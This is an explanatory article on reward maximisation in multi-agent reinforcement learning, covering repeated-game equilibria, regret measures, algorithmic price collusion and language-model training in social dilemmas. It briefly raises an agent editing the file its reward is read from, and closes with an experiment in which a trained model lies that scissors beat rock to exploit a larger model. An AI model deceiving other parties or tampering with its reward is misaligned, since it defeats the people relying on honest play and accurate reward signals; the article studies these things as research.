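# Whether reward-maximising behaviour in multi-agent games reflects the designed objective

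## What is being compared when an agent is said to maximise its reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, and training then makes actions followed by high rewards more likely. Researchers have used it to train agents to play backgammon, Go and video games, and they also use it to adjust language models. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

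Such agents are usually described as maximising reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) write in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward", so the designer has to choose rewards such that an agent maximising them also does what the designer wants. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the underlying idea, known as the reward hypothesis, that a designer can express a goal as a reward signal. For example, a reward of −1 for every step can express the goal of finding a short path through a maze. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on designing rewards with the help of language models, contains the stronger claim that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned".

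Saying that an agent maximises its reward leaves open what its behaviour is being compared with. It could be what the designer wanted, the reward the program computed, what the training procedure favoured, or what the trained agent pursues. These may all coincide in a maze with one agent, but they differ more easily in a game, partly because each player's best behaviour depends on the other players.

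### Games and returns

A game, in the sense of game theory, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game the same players meet round after round and can react to past moves. The most studied example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. A convenient set of payoffs, with the row player's payoff first, is this:

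| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Experimenters vary the rewards but keep their order. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) gives the two usual conditions. Defecting on a cooperator must bring the highest reward, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Two rounds of mutual cooperation must also give a player more in total (here 6) than one round of exploiting the other player and one of being exploited (here 4), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

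The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does so. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) measures "worse off" by the sum of all the agents' rewards over the game.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it has observed. For a player who remembers only the previous round of the prisoner's dilemma there are four situations to distinguish (both cooperated, both defected, only the player defected, only the other did), so the policy amounts to four probabilities of cooperating, plus some way of starting. What the agent earns over the whole game is its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted:

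G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next round's reward counts relative to this round's. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. A reward of r in every round, forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 endless mutual cooperation is worth 3/0.1 = 30 to each player and endless mutual defection is worth 1/0.1 = 10. Where policies or payoffs involve chance, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

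A best response is a policy that earns the highest return when the other players' policies are fixed. A set of policies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the others. When two people play the prisoner's dilemma once, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

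Repetition without a known last round changes this. Suppose a player follows grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever. Against this player, steady cooperation returns 30 at γ = 0.9. Defecting at once returns 4 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, which adds up to 9 after discounting, for a total of at most 13. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation gives the higher return whenever γ exceeds 1/3. Two grim-trigger players are thus in equilibrium with 30 each, and two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, with 10 each. If "both players maximise their return" means that neither could do better against the other's policy, it is true of both pairs, so it can't be used to predict which one will occur.

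### How a reward changes an agent

Most of the experiments on learning in games use one of two families of training methods. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best-looking action from then on. After each round the method corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another.

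Suppose that both players cooperated last round and the agent's estimate for defecting is now 18. It defects as an experiment while the other player cooperates, and receives 4. Its highest estimate for any action in the new situation, where it has just exploited a cooperator, is 15. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 4 + 0.9 × 15 = 17.5, and the estimate for defecting moves a tenth of the way there, from 18 to 17.95. The estimate falls even though the agent received the highest payoff in the game, because it also covers future rounds.

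Policy-gradient methods do without such a table. They adjust the policy directly, through a list of numbers θ which in a neural network are its weights. The basic version, REINFORCE, uses the update

θ ← θ + α G ∇π(a | s, θ) / π(a | s, θ)

where π(a | s, θ) is the probability with which the agent takes action a in situation s, and ∇π is the direction in which a change of θ raises that probability fastest. A high return therefore pushes the agent strongly towards repeating what it did. The division by π compensates for the fact that frequent actions get more updates.

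The arithmetic is easiest in a version that Sutton and Barto give for a single situation. The agent has a numerical preference H for each action and defects with probability exp H(D) / (exp H(D) + exp H(C)). After a reward r, the preference for the chosen action changes by α(r − b)(1 − π), where α is the step size, b is the average reward so far and π is the probability of that action. With two actions, the other preference changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose both preferences start at 0, so that the agent defects half the time, with b = 2 and α = 0.1. If the agent defects while the other player cooperates, it receives 4. Its preference for defecting rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, its preference for cooperating falls to −0.1, and its probability of defecting rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. If the other player had also defected, the reward of 1 would have been below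 average and the probability would have fallen to about 0.475. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, a single update can therefore raise or lower the probability of defecting, but on average updates raise it.

The Q-learning agent stores estimates of return, while the other agent stores preferences. Sutton and Barto point out that preferences have no interpretation in terms of reward, and adding 1,000 to every preference doesn't change the agent's behaviour. An agent that stores preferences can learn to defect reliably without representing the payoff for defecting.

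In games, researchers often apply either method to each agent separately, using that agent's own reward and treating the other players as a fixed part of the environment. An agent trained this way is an independent learner. Piche and colleagues trained language models as independent learners, using a method related to REINFORCE, and the models ended up with the payoffs of selfish play in all three social dilemmas tested.

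### Four things that can come apart

Recent work on reward design already distinguishes the instruction, the reward and the learned policy. *RDA* (2026) defines the designer's problem as finding the reward function R that maximises S(L(E, R), I), where I is the instruction, E the environment, L the learning algorithm and S the score. The algorithm uses the reward to produce a policy, and the score compares that policy with the instruction, not with the reward. *MLREF* gives nearly the same definition, in which the policy also depends on the algorithm and the environment. Its claim that the reward entirely determines behaviour is therefore right only when those two are held constant, and in a game the environment includes the other players.

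For agents in games, it helps to distinguish four things. The designed objective is what the designer wants the agent, or the group of agents, to achieve. The specified reward is the number that the training process computes and gives the agent after it acts. What the training process selects for is the property that makes one policy more likely than another to survive training. The learned goal is what the trained agent's choices aim at, so far as they aim at anything.

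In a hypothetical example, two rival paint shops on the same street each buy a pricing agent that sets a high or a low price every morning. Real firms use such software, for example in online sales and at petrol stations. As in the table above, the day's profits in hundreds of pounds are 3 each if both prices are high and 1 each if both are low. If one shop undercuts the other, it makes 4 and its rival makes 0. "Cooperating" here means keeping prices high, which benefits the shops but not their customers.

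The first owner wants a profitable business in ten years' time. A training program cannot wait that long, so she has to choose a reward that it can compute each evening. Suppose she chooses the day's profit plus a bonus for every customer who comes in, because she believes that busy shops prosper. The agent can then collect the bonus by selling paint at cost. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this kind of error in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People tend to write into a reward both what they want for itself and what they believe will lead to it, and the paper gives a simple example in which mixing the two even slightly leads to very poor results, judged by what people want for itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the gap between the designer's preferences and a proxy reward as the ordinary case, since those preferences are complex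 and hard to state exactly.

However, some gaps between objective and reward are deliberate. Sutton and Barto report experiments in which an agent with limited information or computing power came closer to the designer's goal when it was rewarded for pursuing a different goal.

Suppose the owner now drops the bonus and rewards profit alone. Her software supplier trains the agent on a recording of last year's prices, in which the rival's price was always high. Because the recorded prices don't react to the agent's, undercutting the rival every day is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 at γ = 0.9, against 30 for matching its price, so training selects for undercutting. When the agent is put to use, the rival's agent responds with low prices, and if it plays grim trigger, the same policy is worth only 13. The reward was stated correctly, but training selected for profit against a rival who never responds,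 which differs from profit against the actual rival. A supplier could also create the opposite mismatch by training many versions and keeping the one with the highest average profit over all client shops. If both rivals are clients, this selects partly for their combined profit.

The algorithm also affects what behaviour is learned, even with one agent. Sutton and Barto compare two methods with the same reward function on a small grid with a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Both agents make a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge, and occasionally falls off. Sarsa, whose estimates allow for the agent's own random moves, learns a longer, safer route and receives more reward during training. The difference would fade if the experimenter gradually reduced the random moves to nothing.

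The last thing to compare is the goal the agent has learned. Suppose that the agent may set any price and that, throughout its training, the rival's price stayed above the wholesale cost of paint. The agent could then make a profit every day by charging slightly less than the rival. If the rival closes down and clears its stock below cost, an agent that has learned to be the cheaper shop will still undercut the rival skilfully, but at a loss. The reward in training did not favour profit over undercutting as a goal, because both earned the same reward every day. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), training selects for low error and for various built-in tendencies, such as one towards simple goals, and a simple goal need not be a desirable one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this failure, goal misgeneralisation,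 from goal misspecification, which is the problem with the customer bonus.

### What the claim could mean

"The agents maximise reward" means something different at each of these levels, and different evidence would settle it. At the level of the designed objective, it means that the reward ranks policies as the designer would. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states this precisely for a designer and a separate learning agent: the designer prefers one policy to another if and only if the first policy's expected total reward eventually becomes and stays higher. This condition concerns the designer's preferences, so it could hold for a reward on which no agent has ever trained.

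When the reward in question is the specified one, the claim naturally means that each agent's policy is a best response to the others. One can check this without knowing how the agents work internally, by fixing the other players' policies and searching for a policy that earns the agent more. The claim about training is weaker and much easier to defend. By construction, the policy-gradient update above moves, on average, in the direction that raises expected reward under the conditions that hold during training. This does not establish where training will end up, especially when the opponent is also changing.

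The claim about the learned goal is the most demanding and is also ambiguous. *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates the thing that training rewards, such as collecting gold coins, from the process that counts the coins, assigns the reward and updates the agent. A pricing agent might aim at profit, or at the profit figure in the file that the training program reads. Both aims lead to the same prices until the agent can edit the file.

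Suppose both shops' agents have settled on charging low prices every day, whatever happened the day before. Each policy is a best response to the other, so both agents are maximising their specified reward. Each owner earns 1 a day when 3 was possible, so if the owners wanted profit, they got little of it. The same prices would satisfy a town council that wanted cheap paint. We can't tell from these prices what either agent is aiming at, since a learned goal of making a profit and a learned goal of never charging more than the other shop would both produce them.

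## What would count as maximising reward when the other players learn too?

For one agent in an unchanging environment, maximising reward means reaching the highest expected return that any policy can achieve. A game has no such fixed maximum. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) point out in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* that the best policy depends on the opponent's strategy and on how the agent's present actions will affect the opponent's later ones, so no policy can be best overall.

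In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a policy's return depends heavily on its opponent. The table gives the return of each policy on the left against each opponent along the top, at γ = 0.9. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates in the first round, then repeats its last action if it received 3 or 4 and switches if it received 0 or 1.

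| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 40 | 10 | 13 | 25.8 |
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 30 | 4.7 | 30 | 30 |

Always defecting earns the most in the first two columns and the least in the last two. Even an agent that can work out which opponent it faces can't earn the maximum against all of them, because it has to make its first move before it has seen anything. To get 40 from an unconditional cooperator, it must defect in round one, which limits it to 13 against grim trigger. If it cooperates in round one, it can still get 30 from grim trigger, but at most 3 + 0.9 × 40 = 39 from the unconditional cooperator. One could ask for the highest average return over a list of likely opponents, but the best strategy would then depend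 on the list.

If the opponent is also learning, the agent's column in the table changes during training. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, note that the original theory of reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, and other learners break that assumption. The opponent also learns partly from the agent's behaviour.

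### Equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A natural substitute for the single-agent optimum is a pair of policies where neither learner can gain by changing its own policy. Usui and Ueda looked for such pairs by having the players take turns computing the optimal policy against the other's current policy. They considered deterministic policies that depend only on the previous round. There are sixteen of these, since a policy picks one of two actions for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Only always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are optimal replies to themselves after all four outcomes over a whole range of discount factors.

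Always defecting is a best response to an opponent who always defects, whatever the discount factor, because cooperating in any round would earn 0 instead of 1 and wouldn't change the opponent's later moves.

For grim trigger, the earlier threshold of γ > 1/3 comes from comparing the return to steady cooperation, 3/(1 − γ), with the return to defecting at once, 4 + γ/(1 − γ). The punishment must also be worth carrying out, and it is. If the other player is going to defect for ever, defecting returns 10 at γ = 0.9, while cooperating once more before defecting returns 9.

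Win-stay lose-shift punishes for only one round. Suppose one of two such players defects after mutual cooperation, receiving 4 while the victim receives 0. In the next round the victim switches to defecting and the defector repeats its action, so both receive 1. Both then switch, and cooperation resumes. Over these two rounds the defector collects 4 + γ instead of 3 + 3γ, and everything later is the same. Cooperating is therefore better if 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2, so the milder punishment works only if players are more patient. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is only slightly better, earning 30 against 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2 for a single defection.

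Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, is surprisingly absent. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating get 30 each at γ = 0.9, and neither can do better against the other. But if one player defects by mistake and the victim retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the players take turns exploiting each other, and the victim's return from then on is 4/(1 − 0.81), about 21. If the victim cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes at once and the return is 30. Tit-for-tat is therefore a best response to itself on the normal path of play, but not in every situation that could arise. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires a best response in every such situation. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat meets Usui and Ueda's conditions only at γ = 1/3, where retaliating and cooperating give the same return.

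### The folk theorem

The equilibria above are a small sample of those that exist. The folk theorem, a classic result about infinitely repeated games, applies to any average payoffs per round that the players could obtain by some mixture of outcomes and that give each player more than the others can hold it down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs.

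In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee at least 1 a round by always defecting. The theorem therefore allows payoffs of 3 each, 2 each or 1.1 each, as well as very unequal ones. Suppose that both players cooperate in odd rounds, that only the row player defects in even rounds, and that both defect forever after any departure from this pattern. At γ = 0.9, the row player's return is about 34.7 and the column player's is about 15.8. If the column player departed from the pattern, its return from that point would be 13 instead of 15.8 in an odd round, and 10 instead of 14.2 in an even round. Both players are at a best response, although one earns more than twice as much as the other.

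The original theorem assumes that players remember the whole history, which no table of estimates can hold. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a version for players who remember a fixed number of recent rounds. If the players are patient enough and their memory is long enough, there is an equilibrium with payoffs as close as one likes to any of those above. The equilibrium can also be strict, meaning that any player who deviates from it gets a lower payoff.

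We can therefore infer almost nothing about the outcome from the fact that each agent is at a best response. No player can be earning less than 1 a round, and the agents can't be a pair like two unconditional cooperators, where either could gain by changing strategy. But we still don't know whether they cooperate, how they divide the gains, or whether a designer would want the result.

### Testing what the agents do

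A researcher can still ask whether each of two trained agents is doing as well as it could. "As well as it could" can be defined precisely in several ways, and these definitions can give opposite answers for the same play.

The most direct is the gain from the best deviation by one player. The researcher freezes the other player's policy π₂, searches for the policy π′ with the highest return V against it, and compares that return with what the agent's own policy π₁ earns:

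gain = max V(π′, π₂) − V(π₁, π₂)

If the gain is zero for every player, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. If it is at most a small number ε for every player, they form an approximate Nash equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium. The gain depends on the discount factor γ. Two grim-trigger players have a gain of zero at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.3 a player who defects at once gets a return of 4.43, compared with 4.29 for cooperating.

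This test requires the other player's policy, not just a record of its moves. A pair of grim-trigger players and a pair of unconditional cooperators both cooperate forever, so their records are identical. At γ = 0.9 the gain is 0 in the first pair and 10 in the second, because an unconditional cooperator never retaliates. If the agents are large neural networks, the researcher has to find π′ by training it, and the training may miss an improvement that exists.

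Regret needs only the record, plus knowledge of the payoffs. It compares what the player earned over n rounds with what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, while the opponent's recorded actions stay as they were:

regret = (1/n) × [payoff from the best fixed action − payoff received]

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews methods that drive a player's average regret towards zero against any opponent. One of them, exponential weights, picks actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher past payoffs. For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 4, his bound implies an expected regret of at most about 0.07 per round after 10,000 rounds, provided that the player learns the payoff the other action would have given. A player can therefore meet the standard of vanishing regret on its own, whereas reaching an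 equilibrium depends on both players.

The weakness of regret is that it assumes the opponent would have acted the same way regardless. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating earns exactly 1 less than defecting in the current round, whatever the other player does, so regret equals the share of rounds in which the player cooperated. Two players who always defect therefore have no regret, while two grim-trigger players who cooperate throughout have the highest regret possible, even though neither could do better at γ = 0.9. Zawadzki and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with the traveller's dilemma, whose only one-shot equilibrium is among its worst outcomes. Higher regret went with higher reward for all but one of the algorithms they tested.

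Swap regret is stricter. For each action, it compares what the player earned in the rounds where they used it with what the best alternative would have earned in those rounds. With two actions, regret and swap regret reach zero together, so showing the difference takes at least three. Suppose the paint shops can set a high, middle or low price. Both charge the high price for 50 days and earn 3 each per day, then both charge the low price for 50 days and earn 1 each per day. On the high days, one shop could have earned 4 by charging the middle price instead, or 2 by charging the low price. On the low days, it would have earned nothing at either other price. The shop made 200 in total. It would also have made 200 by always charging the middle price, which is the best fixed price, so it has no regret. But it would have made 250 by charging the middle price on the high days only, so its swap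 regret is 0.5 a day.

Hartline shows that if no player has swap regret, the recorded combinations of actions form a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator drew one of those combinations at random and privately told each player only its own part, nobody would gain by disobeying. Hartline also shows that if the players merely have no regret, the record satisfies a weaker condition, in which nobody would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the mediator's advice. Play that cycles for ever can satisfy both conditions. Both also apply only to the stage game, the single round, and leave out how a player's action changes what its opponents do in later rounds.

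The difference matters when an opponent tries to exploit the learner. In a game that Hartline analyses, an opponent who plays one action for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half earns about 1 a round from a learner that relies on cumulative averages. An opponent who committed to a fixed strategy could earn at most 0. A learner with vanishing swap regret prevents this exploitation in finite games where the players know the payoffs, but games with private information need stronger conditions.

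### Swap regret as a standard for competitive prices

Hartline presents a proposal to use this measure in regulation, under which a seller counts as competitive if its prices have vanishing swap regret. Any seller can meet the standard without its rivals' help, known algorithms achieve it, and a regulator can check it from pricing data without reading the seller's code. The check works only if the seller tries every price with some minimum probability. The number of rounds required grows with the inverse square of both that probability and the tolerated regret, so halving the tolerated regret takes about four times as much data.

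A pass means that the seller missed little profit from day to day, given the prices its rivals actually charged. A pass does not prove competition if the regulator does not know the seller's costs. The regulator then has to assume whichever costs make the seller's regret smallest, so a low-cost seller's high price can look like a high-cost seller's competitive price. Hartline reports a simulation with Q-learning sellers in which the audit missed excessive prices for this reason. A failure does not prove collusion either, because a seller who overcharges out of ignorance also fails.

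The standard does not test whether an agent maximises its return. At γ = 0.9, two shops that always charge the low price pass with a return of 10 each, while two that keep prices high by grim trigger fail with 30 each. The shops using grim trigger fail even though each is playing a best response to the other in the repeated game. A regulator would agree with this ranking, because the threat of retaliation keeps those prices high, but an owner who specified discounted profit as the reward would reverse it.

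### A tournament of learning algorithms

The remaining test is to play an agent against a fixed set of opponents and see how much it earns. The opponents react during play, so the test doesn't need a theory of how they would have reacted. But the ranking depends on which opponents are in the set. Averaged over all four opponents in the table at the start of this section, grim trigger comes first with 24.8 and always-defect comes last with 22.2. Against only the two unconditional opponents, always-defect comes first with 25 and grim trigger gets 19.5.

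Zawadzki and colleagues compared eleven algorithms, including Q-learning, several gradient methods and a random baseline, by pairing each with every algorithm, including itself. The pairs played 600 two-player games from 13 generators, with between two and ten actions per player and payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each of the 72,600 matches lasted 100,000 rounds, and the researchers recorded the last 10,000. Their Q-learner had no memory of earlier rounds, kept one estimate per action and treated the opponent as noise.

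This simple method did as well as any other in the study. Its average reward was 0.714, statistically indistinguishable from the best gradient method's 0.710, while the random baseline got 0.480. It also had the lowest average regret, 0.008, and no regret at all in 89.5% of its matches. No algorithm was best against every opponent. The researchers then treated the choice of algorithm as a game, with average reward as the payoff. When they resampled their data to check the result's stability, both players choosing Q-learning was an equilibrium of that game in 90.2% of the samples.

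Q-learning's matches ended with payoffs consistent with an equilibrium of the repeated game 76.8% of the time, more often than any other algorithm's. This figure bears most directly on reward maximisation, but it does not measure how often the agents were playing a best response. By the folk theorem, payoffs are consistent with an equilibrium if both players earn at least what they could have guaranteed themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation between two unconditional cooperators would count, though either could gain by defecting. A cooperative equilibrium of that game requires a means of punishing deviations, which Zawadzki and colleagues say the algorithms they studied lack. The percentage also partly reflects the opponents, since a match with the random player could fail the test because the random player's payoff was too low.

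### When learning leads to an equilibrium

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a convergence result for Q-learners that remember recent rounds, which lets them represent punishments. The result applies to any strict subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players remember a fixed number of rounds. If the agents' estimates start close enough to the equilibrium's values, and the step sizes are small enough and shrink over time, the agents' preferred actions remain those of the equilibrium forever with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They prove a similar result for a family of gradient methods.

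At γ = 0.9 all three equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma derived above are strict, so each has a surrounding region of starting points from which Q-learners will probably stay with it. At least by this argument, learning does not narrow down the folk theorem's long list of outcomes, because almost every outcome on it can be learned from some starting point. The paper's conclusion calls algorithmic collusion "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", which is more than the theorem supports. The paper leaves open how large the regions are, and so how likely agents are to fall into one from an ordinary start, which experiments will have to determine.

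Researchers have also studied what agents would need to believe for convergence to be guaranteed from any starting point. A well-known theorem of Kalai and Lehrer covers players who, instead of treating each other as part of the environment, assign a probability to each policy the other might be using, update these probabilities as they watch, and always play the best reply to their beliefs. Such players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each initially gave some positive probability to the policy the other is actually using. Theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

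The grain of truth condition requires each player to assign some probability to the policy the other actually uses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains why this is hard to meet. Suppose the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only policies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect for ever". The best reply to any beliefs about these policies also has this form, so the condition holds, and the players end up either cooperating for ever or, from some round on, defecting for ever. If tit-for-tat is added to the list, the best reply is no longer on it, so each player uses a policy that the other had ruled out. In general, working out the best reply to a set of policies takes more computing power than running any policy in the set.

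Leike and colleagues get round this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that use the device. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases. They use it to construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best replies to beliefs about which policies in the set the other players use. A computer can approximate the device ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is at any point.

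Even then, the players must know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each starts out nearly certain that departing from a particular routine would mean zero reward forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so the coins match in two thirds of the rounds. The player who loses more often could win every round by anticipating the other's pattern, but it believes that trying anything else is too dangerous. Agents that explore enough avoid this problem. If all players use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while, the probability that each plays close to a best response tends to 1 in any computable game. This result still covers only situations that come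 up in play. Two such agents that settle on cooperation may respond badly to a defection, because neither has learned what follows one.

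## Why can training each agent on its own reward leave all of them with less?

Repeated games have many equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one a pair of learners will reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, independent learners trained by policy gradient tend to reach the equilibrium where both always defect, which gives each the lowest reward possible in any equilibrium. The cause is easiest to see when neither player remembers earlier rounds.

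### Two learners without memory

Suppose that the first player cooperates with probability p in every round and the second with probability q. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first player's expected reward per round is

3pq + 4(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q

Each player's cooperation lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first earns 1 − p + 3q on average and the second earns 1 − q + 3p.

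A policy-gradient learner changes p in the direction that raises its own reward with q held fixed. The slope of 1 − p + 3q with respect to p is −1 for every value of p and q, so the learner always moves towards defection. If p and q rose together, each player's reward would rise at a rate of −1 + 3 = 2. An independent learner's update does not include this joint gain because it treats q as part of the environment.

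Suppose both players start with a 0.8 probability of cooperating, where each earns 2.6, and each update moves a player's probability by 0.1 times the slope of its own reward. After one update, both probabilities are 0.7. The first player's reward would have risen to 2.7 if only it had changed, but because both changed, each earns 2.4. Each further update lowers both rewards by another 0.2. After eight updates in total, both players always defect and earn 1.

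Learners that estimate the slope from sampled games move in the same direction on average, though those that store preferences slow down as p approaches 0 or 1. Giving weight to future rewards does not prevent the loss. At γ = 0.9 every figure is ten times as large, so the return falls from 26 to 10.

### What a partner with memory changes

Now let the second player cooperate with probability a if the first player cooperated last round, and with probability b if it defected. The first player still ignores the past. Cooperating costs it 1 now, but raises the partner's chance of cooperating next round by a − b, which is worth 3γ(a − b). The slope per round becomes

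−1 + 3γ(a − b)

At γ = 0.9 this is positive if a − b exceeds about 0.37. Against tit-for-tat, where a = 1 and b = 0, it is 1.7. Steady cooperation against tit-for-tat returns 30 and steady defection returns 13, the same as against grim trigger. So a player using the update rule that led to mutual defection above would learn to cooperate if its partner already reciprocated.

An agent rarely meets such a partner early in training. An untrained policy tends to act much the same way whatever happened last round, so a and b are nearly equal. Even if a and b were random numbers between 0 and 1, a would exceed b by at least 0.37 only about one time in five.

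Training also does little to create reciprocity, because each player would need the other to reciprocate first. If one player ignores the past, its partner gains by defecting whether that player last cooperated or defected. The partner's gradient lowers a, its probability of cooperating after cooperation, in proportion to how often the first player cooperates. It lowers b, its probability of cooperating after defection, in proportion to how often the first player defects. If the first player cooperates 80% of the time, a falls four times as fast as b, and any reciprocity the partner began with wears away.

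Agents that each learn from their own reward can all end up with less even when they can see each other's policies. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), naive learners, which ignore each other's learning, arrived at mutual defection although cooperative policies were available.

### Early experiments

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained various Q-learners. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat player. They had difficulty against another Q-learner, partly because the other learner kept changing and partly because it did not start with a policy that encouraged cooperation. The learners with longer memories, tables instead of neural networks, and longer exploration did best. Later papers often cite this work as showing that Q-learners end up defecting against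 each other, which is a stronger claim than the one in its abstract.

The evidence for policy gradients is cleaner. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a memory of one round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. The payoffs were 0, −1, −2 and −3, and with γ at 0.96 the agents valued future rewards enough for cooperative equilibria to exist. Yet over 50 runs they averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the −2 of mutual defection. The researchers computed each gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise as the cause.

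### Language models in three social dilemmas

These agents started from random weights. A language model has already learned from human writing and been trained to be polite and helpful, so it might already have the reciprocity that a small network lacks. Piche and colleagues tested this on open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

The researchers used a multi-agent form of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training language models. Like the preference update described earlier, it compares an agent's return with an average, here the agent's average return in other games with the same random events. Each model played both sides, and they trained each side as an independent learner.

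The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Because the game is probably in the models' training data, its name was left out of the prompts and the two actions were labelled A and B. With these payoffs, the slope of a memoryless player's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −(1 + q), where q is the opponent's probability of cooperating. The incentive to defect is therefore twice as strong against an opponent who always cooperates as against one who always defects.

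In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each player values each kind of item at 1 or 10 apiece, both can see all the values, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. The players simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If their demands exceed the supply, they receive shares in proportion to what they asked for. Asking for everything is therefore safe for each player but wasteful when both do it, since half of the items go to the player who values them less.

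The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, state how many coins they demand, and then see both hands before the next round. If both demand all the coins, each gets five, and a player averages (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 a round. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, the average is 50.

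In all three games, every model's average reward converged to the level of greedy play. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began above that level and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above it for a while and then fell back. The Llama and Gemma models started those two games with low rewards and went straight to the greedy level, so training did not destroy any earlier cooperation in them. Their final rewards were lower than what was available, but no lower than their starting rewards.

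The models' learned behaviour fits the derivation. In Split No-Comm, they asked for the maximum of every item, including those they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they truthfully told each other which hand they held, and then both demanded all the coins.

The fixed length of the games, ten rounds each, does not seem to explain the lack of cooperation. Players who can foresee the last round have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. But Piche and colleagues report no difference when they varied the length at random, and a different training method, described below, produced cooperation in games of the same length. The size of the models is a more serious limitation, because a much stronger model might keep reciprocating under the same training.

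### A fixed opponent and a shared reward

Two further experiments help locate the cause. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger open model from OpenAI. The larger model's weights stayed fixed, and it ran with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between them kept widening. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its opponent should ask for less, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the other experiment, a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the same pattern appeared after about 150 steps.

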